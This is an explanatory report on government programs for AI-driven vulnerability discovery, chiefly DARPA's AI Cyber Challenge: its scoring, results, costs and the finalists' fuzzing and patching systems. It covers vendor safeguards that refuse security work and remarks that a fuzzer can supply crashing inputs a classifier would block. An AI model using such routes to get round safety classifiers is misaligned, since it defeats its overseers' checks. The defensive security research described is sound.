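# Government programs for AI-driven vulnerability discovery and cyber defense

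## What these programs do and why access to commercial models matters

Several US government bodies run or fund programs that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and repair software flaws and defend computer networks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for such AI systems that ended in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans federal code and coordinates repairs. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center, and the national laboratories have their own projects.

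This work often relies on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which companies usually sell as a remote service. A remote service can be unsuitable for a state project, meaning a government-run or government-backed effort such as training advanced AI, if the project's systems are classified, isolated or otherwise closed. The project still has software and networks to protect, but it may not be free to use the best commercial tools.

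### From unknown flaw to installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. One that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and it has no fix.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual steps from discovering a flaw to installing a fix. Whoever discovers the flaw reports it to the software's supplier or to a coordinator such as CISA. The supplier checks the report, ranks it against other reports, then develops and tests a fix, ideally a patch to the code. Users then learn from a public notice that they need the patch. Whoever runs the software has to install it, so flaws discovered by an AI system don't make anyone safer until that happens.

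A good vulnerability report helps get a flaw fixed faster. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with the NSA and agencies from three other countries, describes the ideal report as containing a minimal demonstration of the flaw, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. The agencies recommend public notices for commercial and open-source software, and non-public disclosure for software that a government has built for its own use. The second recommendation would apply to most of a state project's own code.

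Fixing a flaw takes time even when the process goes smoothly. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests open-source software, found a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. The flaw had probably been in the code for two decades. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and a fix came out on October 16 (Google, 2024).

### A parser that crashes

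Suppose a program opens image files, and each file carries the photographer's name. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the name, and the parser (the code that reads the file) copies the name into that space without checking its length. Ordinary names fit, but a 300-byte name overwrites whatever is stored after that space. The program will probably crash, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may get it to run his own instructions.

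Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, is the standard automatic method for finding this sort of mistake. The documentation of Open Secura, an open-source project, describes a three-step loop in which the fuzzer generates an input, feeds it to the code under test and watches for abnormal behavior. A fuzzer produces only bytes, so somebody has to write a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes those bytes to one part of the software. The sample harness in LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for one such fuzzer, is a function with two lines in its body, but harnesses for real software take more thought. If none of them leads to the code that reads the photographer's name, the fuzzer can run for years without reaching the flaw.

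Once the fuzzer finds an overlong name that crashes the program, the file containing it is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. Anyone can run it again. It also helps test the patch, because the same file should no longer crash the patched program, while ordinary images should still open. A patch can pass these automatic checks and still be semantically incorrect, meaning that it leaves the flaw in place or changes the program's intended behavior. For example, if the image format allows names of 200 bytes and the patch rejects everything above 64, the crash is gone but some legitimate files no longer open. A test suite with only short names will not catch the error.

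Language models were first used in this process to write harnesses. By late 2024, Google's model was also fixing harnesses that failed to compile, running them and sorting the resulting crashes. The new harnesses reached more code in 272 projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities, all in software that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One vulnerability was in a cJSON library function for which a person had already written a harness, so the gain did not come only from previously untested code.

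Repair requires more of a model, which by itself only turns text into text. To fix the parser, the model needs an agent scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a workflow. The scaffold lets it search the source code, compile a changed version, run the PoV and keep track of what it has already tried. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, works in roughly this way. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz now sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the relevant source code, that the agent pursues several hypotheses about the cause in parallel, and that the pipeline tests each patch in an isolated environment. Google engineers still read the proposed patches before maintainers see them.

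Kilian and Ingram also defend the older method. They argue that scanners that rely purely on AI agents often produce many false reports, and that continuous scanning with a frontier model costs more than most projects can afford. They work for the company that runs OSS-Fuzz, so they are probably somewhat biased, but others can check their point about false reports by testing whether reported crashes can be reproduced.

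### The Cyber Grand Challenge

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is software that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. These systems date back to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which program manager Mike Walker launched in 2013. Analysts at the time estimated that a flaw lasted ten months on average before someone found and patched it, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Walker wanted machines to find and patch flaws in seconds.

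More than 100 teams started the contest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* records a 24-hour qualifier in June 2015 with 131 programs, from which seven teams advanced, and a final in Las Vegas in August 2016 with 82 programs over 96 rounds. The organizers commissioned every program for the contest. One practice sample, preserved in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of released samples*, had a classic buffer overflow, the same mistake as in the image parser above. The competing machines received only binaries, the compiled form of a program without its source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), a paper on one finalist's system, explains that DECREE offered just seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system).

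None of the systems used language models, which were not available then, as Zhang, Park and colleagues note in *SoK* (2026). The leading systems relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program reach a given point. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

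The final took place on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Corpora*, so a CRS can work without any vendor's service. However, the final used small, custom-made programs under a stripped-down operating system, and Walker claimed only a "proof of principle." The AI Cyber Challenge later used real open-source software and gave its teams commercial language models.

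### Code and networks

A finalist in 2016 could defend a program by replacing it with a repaired version, or by leaving it unchanged and installing a network filter to block hostile traffic. The filter had to distinguish attacks from legitimate use because the organizers mixed rivals' attacks with up to 1,050 ordinary test requests per program in each round.

Both lines of defense have since adopted AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, lists detecting vulnerabilities in source code and analyzing network traffic among defenders' current uses of AI. A team looking for flaws in code can test a copy offline for days and confirm every finding with a PoV, but a team looking for an intruder has to judge live traffic and logs while the attack is under way, without anything as conclusive as a crash to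 confirm what it finds.

Good code does not keep every intruder out. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to get into several devices with stolen passwords. The owners had weak passwords and no second login step, so a software patch would not have helped. DARPA's contests and CISA's code scanning deal mostly with flaws in software, while much of the work at the NSA and the national laboratories concerns networks. A state project needs to address both software and networks, and success with one is poor evidence of how well it will do with the other.

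### Five ways to lose a frontier model

Vendors may decide who gets their strongest security models. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, was for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, was for a small number of trusted partners. A US government project might well get onto such a list, but a foreign project, or one too secret to describe to a vendor, is less likely to. Governments can also influence these lists. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

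A government can also forbid its agencies or contractors to use a vendor's products, even if the vendor is still willing to sell and the model still works. A competitor's model is then the obvious substitute, but the project has to retest everything it built around the old one.

How an export order affects customers depends on how the vendor complies. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

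A project with an account in good standing can still find that the model refuses security work. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block whatever looks dangerous or ambiguous, and it counts looking for vulnerabilities as ambiguous. OpenAI's public GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The safeguards make a large difference. In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Those requests covered tasks such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins, so the 1.5% figure is a poor guide to ordinary code review. It is more relevant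 to the proof stage, where a defender's request looks most like an attacker's. A fuzzer can still supply the crashing input at that stage, because it doesn't go through a classifier.

Finally, the network may have no outside connection, so the project cannot use a remote service even if the contract allows it. Either a vendor must agree to install a model inside the network, or the project must use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines. Some projects that do have a connection will not want to send their code over it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which a classified project could hardly accept.

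A downloaded model avoids most of these obstacles because nobody can switch it off remotely. It may still refuse some requests because of its training, and a government can ban it like any other product.

### What an in-house program would have to supply

The defensive capability has five parts, and a government program that loses access to the model may still be able to provide some of them.

- The model reads code, suggests causes and drafts harnesses and patches. This is the part that all five restrictions threaten. Among GAO's policy options is a fallback for critical functions when an AI system fails or becomes unavailable, but by that it means rule-based tools or manual procedures, which would keep the work going without replacing what the model did.
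- The agent scaffold is ordinary software, so a project can write its own or copy somebody else's. DARPA required the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge to publish their systems, as Kim, Han and colleagues report in *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account. A scaffold tuned to one model may do worse with another.
- Computing power is necessary with or without a language model, because fuzzing consumes a great deal of it. In the AI Cyber Challenge final each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use, by Zhang and colleagues' account. A project that runs its own model has to find the hardware for that as well.
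- Skilled staff write the difficult harnesses, weed out false reports and catch the patches that pass every test and are still wrong. Experts whom GAO consulted named the shortage of AI skills, along with cost, as an obstacle for defenders.
- Remediation means confirming a reported vulnerability, writing a fix and installing it on the affected systems. For its own code a state project is supplier and user at once and can move as fast as its staff allow. A flaw in a public library is more awkward. The project can report it, and perhaps give away something about what it runs, or it can keep a private patch, which it will have to carry over to every new release while everyone else stays exposed.

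## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the contest and its 2025 results

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2023, a contest to build cyber reasoning systems for the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and banks depend on. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined in March 2024 and added to the prize money.

### The semifinal

Forty-two teams entered. In the semifinal of August 2024, their systems searched five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite, for 59 flaws the organizers had planted. To reach the final, a team had to find flaws of more than one type, according to the AIxCC results dashboard. Together the systems found 22 of the 59 and patched 15. One system also found a real flaw in SQLite. Program manager Andrew Carney recalled in OpenSSF's podcast interview *From Skepticism to Success* (2026) that the teams had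 only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing at that stage. Seven teams advanced, and each received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to the security company Trail of Bits (2025), one of the seven.

The organizers then changed a scoring rule for the final. In the semifinal, a system earned credit for a patch only if it had also produced its own PoV for the flaw, which hurt systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a PoV, and the organizers tested the patch against all teams' PoVs.

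### What the finalists had to do

The scored round of the final began on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours. DARPA cut off each team's access to its own cloud account at the start, so nobody could restart a crashed program. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved commercial models and whatever they needed to build the software. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models. Submissions made after a team overspent either budget would not count, but no team used up either one.

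The organizers created 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source repositories, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest repository, libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, has 4.9 million. Five more challenges had no fuzzing harnesses and did not count toward the score.

The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities of 34 types. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, using old flaws as inspiration rather than reusing them, because a model might have seen the original fixes in its training data. A few were real flaws that the organizers came across while preparing the challenges, although DARPA calls all 63 synthetic. The AIxCC archive describes one real flaw in Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. A tool in the library extracts files without checking their names, so a malicious document can place a file outside the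 intended folder.

DARPA counted a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input passed through one of the supplied harnesses crashed the program. Some dangerous behavior, such as running a command hidden in the input, does not crash a program by itself, so the organizers used sanitizers, which halt a program when they detect forbidden behavior. This definition automated most of the judging but narrowed the contest. The systems could score without writing harnesses, and a missing permission check that never caused a crash was out of scope. A state project's own code would probably have no harnesses at the start and may well have missing permission checks of this kind.

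Sixteen of the 48 challenges were full scans, in which a system searched an entire codebase, as a developer might before a release. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system received a codebase and a proposed change to it, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. For example, if a change switched on a feature whose existing code was already broken, the flaw counted because no input could have reached it before. The changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines.

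During the round, the organizers also sent out 13 reports in the format that static analyzers use. A static analyzer inspects source code without running it and flags suspicious places, often wrongly. Eight reports described real problems in the code and five did not. None came with a PoV, and each system had to judge which were correct.

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by the maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, describes the six planted in that project. In one, the code copied a field from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, the same mistake as in the image parser described earlier. Three were null-pointer errors in the code for invented protocols. The maintainer thought the flaws were rather straightforward and suspected that many current tools would find them, though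 he had not looked closely at other projects. Zhang and colleagues later tested all 63 planted flaws in a laboratory, and ordinary fuzzing without any language model found 34.

The curl maintainer was also puzzled by a fifth challenge in his project, which was listed with no vulnerabilities. It was probably one of the eight delta scans in which the organizers had planted no flaws, so that the systems could look for real, unknown ones.

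### How the scoring worked

A system could submit four things for each flaw.

| Submission | Most points | Condition for earning them |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | The input reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | The patched code builds, passes its functional tests and withstands every known PoV for the flaw |
| Report assessment | 1 | The system judges a static-analysis report correctly |
| Bundle | 7 | The system correctly groups the PoV, patch and report that concern the same flaw |

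Patches earned the most points because they save developers the most work. A patch had to stop every crash that any team had triggered through the same flaw, plus any that the organizers had prepared. DARPA also ruled out repairs that merely hide the problem. For example, if a program crashed because it released the same piece of memory twice, a system could not fix this by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

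A bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to three points for a matching report. A wrong bundle lost the same amount. Without a report, a perfect score on one flaw was 12 points: two for the PoV, six for the patch and four for the bundle.

Points for the first three kinds of submission decreased over time. The multiplier was 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), so an instant submission kept its full value and a last-minute one kept half. For report assessments, timing began when the organizers sent the report.

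DARPA then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. At 50% accuracy the factor is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%. At 40% it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a loss of about 13%. Zhang and colleagues give the same penalties.

Suppose a challenge lasts eight hours and contains one flaw.

1. The system submits a working PoV after two hours. The time multiplier is 0.5 + 6/16 = 0.875, so the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
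2. It submits a good patch after four hours. The multiplier is 0.5 + 4/16 = 0.75, and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
3. It bundles the two correctly, for half of 6.25, or 3.125 points. The total is now 9.375.
4. Along the way it also submitted three patches that left the flaw in place. Three of its six submissions were therefore correct, the accuracy factor is 0.9375, and the final score is about 8.8.

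The three bad patches lowered the system's score by only about 0.6 points. Duplicate PoVs carried no penalty. Neither did patches that built but failed the functional tests, since human developers also revise patches after a failed test. A volunteer maintainer who had to read three useless patches for every good one would judge the system more harshly than its score suggests.

### The final standings

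Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits took $3 million for second place, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, took $1.5 million for third.

| Team | Final score | Correct submissions | Working PoVs | Accepted patches | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
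| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

The scores and accuracy rates are from Carney's award-ceremony slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Spending is from Zhang and colleagues. Multiplying their submission counts by the accuracy rates gives the numbers of PoVs and patches, which cover both real and planted flaws. For Trail of Bits, this gives 28 PoVs and 19 patches, the same numbers the company reported.

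Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits, and with it $1.5 million in prize money, because of the accuracy factor. Before the penalty, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points, about 7%, and Trail of Bits lost less than one. Theori would have lost about 9.5% if DARPA had applied the formula once to its overall accuracy of 44%. The loss was smaller because DARPA applied the factor to each challenge separately, and Theori's wrong submissions came mostly in bursts on a few challenges.

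The standings are a poor guide to how well each system could find and fix flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, or whether a system kept running for all 143 hours. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code lost the team most of its patch points, so it ended with 41 working proofs of vulnerability and three patches. Team Atlanta's system scored throughout but silently failed on every Apache POI challenge. A government team running such a system on its own machines would have to guard against these ordinary engineering failures whatever model it used.

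### What share of the flaws the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. In August 2025 DARPA reported these results as 77% and 61%, based on a total of 70 planted flaws, and outlets such as CyberScoop repeated the percentages. The contest administrator later reviewed the list and reduced the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from September 22, the host still gave the total as 70.

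The correction also contains a mistake. In the amended announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA says the teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified". The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws but 80% of the 54 that their systems identified.

These percentages combine the results of seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any of them found it, and no single system came close to the combined total. The winner produced 43 working PoVs and 31 accepted patches, some of them for real flaws that are not among the 63. A project that installs one system should expect results closer to a single team's than to the combined figures.

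The systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the 2025 final, up from 37% in the 2024 semifinal, and patched 68%, up from 25%. Most of the improvement was in discovery, because the systems had already patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found in the semifinal, compared with 43 of 54 in the final. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes, not including a maintainer's review or the installation of the fix.

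It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better AI. The teams had another year to work, and the models improved. But each team could also spend up to $135,000 in the final, the software was different, and a patch no longer needed a PoV from the same system. The organizers had also switched to the standard packaging of OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, so the teams spent less effort adapting their systems to each project.

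### How many real flaws the systems found

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and three different totals are in print.

- DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C code and 12 in Java. The teams had patches for 11 of them, all in Java. The count was provisional, since Carney's slides promised more information once disclosure to the maintainers was complete.
- Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organizers' full database as it was updated, count 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects, with 12 patched.
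- The disclosure effort arrived at 27 in May 2026. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit, had hired the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings before anyone contacted a maintainer. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, as reported by Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*.

The rise from 18 to 25 is to be expected when people go through the logs after a hurried first count. The figure of 27 is slightly different because it counts crashes that Ada Logics could reproduce, including some that did not matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect any type of error when the library processes a document, so they do not treat an error as a vulnerability. Other issues had disappeared by the time Ada Logics looked because the projects had changed their code. OSS-Fuzz had already found another issue, which was still waiting for a fix.

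The lists also differ, with Woeste naming six affected projects and Zhang and colleagues counting ten. A count of real bugs in the twenties is reasonable, depending on how one groups similar crashes. The number of new, exploitable vulnerabilities is lower, and none of the three totals gives it. One of DARPA's original 18, for example, was a flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, that the maintainers had found and patched in parallel.

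Even so, each of the seven teams, including Lacrosse, found at least one real flaw. The organizers had not planted these flaws, so finding them is better evidence that such systems can help with software in actual use.

### What a repaired flaw cost

DARPA's announcement puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Carney's slides define a task as a single success of any kind (a PoV, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle), rather than a whole challenge or a repaired flaw. A system that handled one flaw well could therefore count three or four successes.

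The $152 figure probably also counts duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and about 430 of those were correct. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw before its system failed, and these make up half the total if they count as successes. Without duplicates, a correct submission cost about $830 on average.

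The cost per distinct flaw is more useful to anyone who wants software repaired. Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 each. This overestimates what a single buyer would pay, because seven teams were paying to solve the same problems. It also leaves out the real flaws, and including the 11 patches for those lowers the figure to about $6,600.

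Individual teams' spending gives a better idea of what one system costs to run. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each accepted patch, Trail of Bits about $2,100 and Theori about $1,600. Carney told OpenSSF that the cost was "tens to hundreds of dollars" for each vulnerability discovered or patch emitted. That can be true of patches emitted, since Theori spent about $500 on each of the 63 patches it submitted, but only 20 were accepted.

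A few thousand dollars for a tested patch may be cheap next to a specialist's time, though DARPA did not compare the systems with human experts on the same flaws. That price would hardly be an obstacle for a large project. Theori spent $31,800 in total on the final, but its system largely stopped scoring after the fourth of seven phases. Team Atlanta's system, which kept scoring throughout, cost $103,300.

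Building the systems cost more, and the figures above don't include that expense. The seven finalists received a total of $14 million after the semifinal, out of a total prize fund of $30.5 million. For development before the final, DARPA also gave each team $100,000 in cloud computing, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in model credits. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, which they pay in $10,000 increments as teams apply their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. A state project that adopts a published system avoids most of the development cost, but it still has to pay people to adapt the system to its code and check the patches.

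## How the finalists' systems worked and what they depended on

All seven finalists' cyber reasoning systems followed roughly the same steps, but the teams differed greatly in how much of the work they gave to language models. The fullest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read every system's code, used the organizers' database and questioned every team. Many of these researchers had competed, mostly for the winning team. They sent their descriptions to all seven teams for checking, and three had time to confirm them.

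### From source code to submitted patch

A system starts by compiling the target, and it needs several builds. Theori, whose system RoboDuck placed third, lists separate builds for debugging, measuring which code an input reaches, each sanitizer and every patch the system tries (Theori, 2025). Theori adds that building unfamiliar software automatically is hard, and that it was possible here only because OSS-Fuzz had already packaged the projects. A state project's private code would not come packaged, so its staff would have to package it first.

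Fuzzing started once a build was ready. Every system ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel, and five began with sample files that the teams had collected before the contest. Six had a language model write starting inputs, known as seeds. The model read the harness to work out the input format, then usually wrote a Python script to generate the files, because models are bad at writing raw bytes directly. In four systems, when the fuzzer got stuck, the model also looked at code that no input had reached and wrote an input to reach it.

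Five systems also had a static analyzer or a model read the code and flag suspicious places. About 99.9% of the reports from RoboDuck's static analyzer, Infer, were wrong, so RoboDuck filtered them in two stages. A model first estimated how likely each report was to be real, at about $0.001 per report. An agent that could browse the source code then examined the top 20%, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, the first stage would cost about $10 and the second about $1,000, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

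The system then has to turn a suspected flaw into a PoV. RoboDuck's agent wrote a Python function that takes meaningful values, such as a username, and packs them into the bytes the harness expects. It tested this function separately, by pausing the program to check that the username had arrived in the right variable, and reused it for every flaw behind the same harness. Five systems passed failed attempts to the fuzzer, which could alter those that nearly worked until they succeeded. Theori found that the fuzzer sometimes crashed the program before the agent did.

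The systems confirmed a PoV by running it and checking for a crash. In a delta scan, Atlantis, the winning system, also ran the input on the old version of the code, because a crash there would mean that the change had not introduced the flaw. One flaw planted in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded valid PoVs.

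The repair component then receives the source code, the PoV, the harness, the functional tests and, in a delta scan, the code change, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. None of these inputs explains the cause of the flaw, and a program often crashes some distance from the actual mistake, so four systems looked for the root cause in a separate step. The model then writes a patch, and the system rebuilds the program and runs the PoV again. Every system except 42-b3yond-6ug's also ran the project's own tests. If something fails, the system gives the model details of the failure and the model tries again. Shellphish's system also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for a way around the fix.

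Finally, the system removes duplicates and submits what is left. A fuzzer can trigger one flaw in dozens of ways, and patching each crash separately wastes money. The systems usually grouped crashes by stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The three leading systems also checked whether an existing patch stopped a new crash. If it did, the new crash probably had the same cause as the one the patch was written for. After this filtering, Atlantis's repair component tried to patch only 47 of the 117 PoVs it received in the final, according to Kim and colleagues.

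### Five overflows in one function

Removing duplicates can go wrong, as it did with shadowsocks-libev, an encrypted proxy program with 19,000 lines of code and a single harness. The organizers planted the same kind of mistake, a buffer overflow, at five different lines of one large function that parses JSON, a common text format for settings. Ordinary fuzzing could find the overflows, and the organizers meant this project to test repair and duplicate removal, according to their notes.

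Some systems grouped crashes by function or general type, so they treated the five overflows as one flaw. They could have told the overflows apart by comparing line numbers, but they would then have counted some flaws more than once, because a single flaw can crash a program at several lines.

The systems did better at repair. Three of them patched overflows for which they had no PoV, although two of the three cannot start a patch without one. Those two had a PoV for one overflow, and while fixing it, the model found and fixed other instances of the same mistake in the function.

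A patch like this also makes the second test for duplicates fail, because it stops all five crashes and they then look like one flaw. This loses points in a contest but doesn't harm the software's owner, whose five flaws are all repaired. It would be worse if a system merged the crashes first and then repaired only one overflow, because it would have discarded the evidence for the other four. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) also warn in *PATCHISLAND*, an account of Atlantis's repair component, that merging patches can produce a complex patch that addresses several issues at once. A maintainer would probably find such a patch harder to review.

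### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The three leading teams used language models in quite different ways.

| | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | RoboDuck (Theori) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Three separate subsystems that combine several fuzzers with models | Standard fuzzers, with inputs written by models | Models read code and write PoVs, with fuzzing as a backup |
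| Repair | Eight agents; the first valid patch wins | A fixed sequence of stages | One agent writes patches and consults another about the code |
| Patches without a PoV | No | No | Yes |
| Accepted patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |

Team Atlanta designed Atlantis so that one failure could not bring down the whole system. It built separate subsystems for C, Java and any language, which shared as little as possible. The C subsystem heavily modified programs at build time to give its fuzzers better feedback. The multi-language subsystem avoided the risk of such modifications and made more use of models. In the surviving logs from the final, the multi-language subsystem accounts for 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed verification.

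Atlantis's eight repair agents included two open-source coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. Together the eight repaired 42 flaws with patches that passed every automatic test. The best single agent, MultiRetrieval, repaired 29 in 36 attempts. It might have repaired more on its own, because it did not run when another agent finished first. But other agents repaired at least three of the flaws it failed to fix, so the variety helped. A small OpenAI model often did better than larger ones, which surprised Team Atlanta.

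Trail of Bits took nearly the opposite approach with Buttercup. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the team's conference slides, includes the design rule "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" Ordinary code controlled the sequence of steps and called a model only for particular jobs, such as writing seeds or patches. The repair component has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python. Trail of Bits says Buttercup used only non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a long chain of intermediate reasoning. These are cheaper, so Buttercup could give them about three times as much text as Atlantis gave its models and still spend less. One of Buttercup's patches was more than 300 lines long, which Trail of Bits says was the longest in the contest.

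RoboDuck relied on models for almost everything. For each PoV, it ran Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 in parallel and stopped the others as soon as one succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found agents that write PoVs directly in five systems, so Theori was wrong to write that no other team had chosen this approach. One of the five was FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found six zero-days in the final. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which compares the teams based on interviews, estimates that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's PoVs came from models.

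RoboDuck began writing a patch while it was still looking for a PoV, so it could submit repairs for flaws it had not managed to trigger. Team Atlanta counted three correct patches of this kind. Theori expected its design to improve without extra work as models got better. By the same logic, losing access to those models would probably hurt RoboDuck more than the other finalists' systems.

### What plain fuzzing and simple agents could do

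The contest scores don't show which of these techniques were worth the effort, so Zhang and colleagues ran laboratory tests of some basic ones on the 63 planted flaws.

They first ran ordinary fuzzers without any language model, on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. Most of the 34 flaws that fuzzing found were in C.

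| | Flaws found by plain fuzzing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Java | 4 of 23 | 17% |

The Java programs often needed carefully structured input, such as valid XML, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The C figure probably overstates how well the systems would do on other software, because about half of the C flaws were in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, where the organizers had mostly planted flaws that fuzzing could find.

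For repair, the researchers tested MultiRetrieval, an agent from Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both agents received a working PoV and a crash report for each flaw. MultiRetrieval fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33, counting only patches that two experts judged correct. Together they fixed 36 different flaws. Model usage cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code.

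Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. Nobody built such a system, and the laboratory agents did not have to find the flaws or handle many projects at once. The result still suggests that a project could get much of the benefit from fairly simple tools. The fuzzing does not depend on a vendor, but both repair agents ran on Anthropic's models.

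### What language models added

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the laboratory fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them.

Some of these flaws require input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form or a spreadsheet with a particular internal structure. Random changes nearly always break such a file, and the program rejects it before the flawed code runs. A model can read the parsing code, work out the format and write a script that produces valid files.

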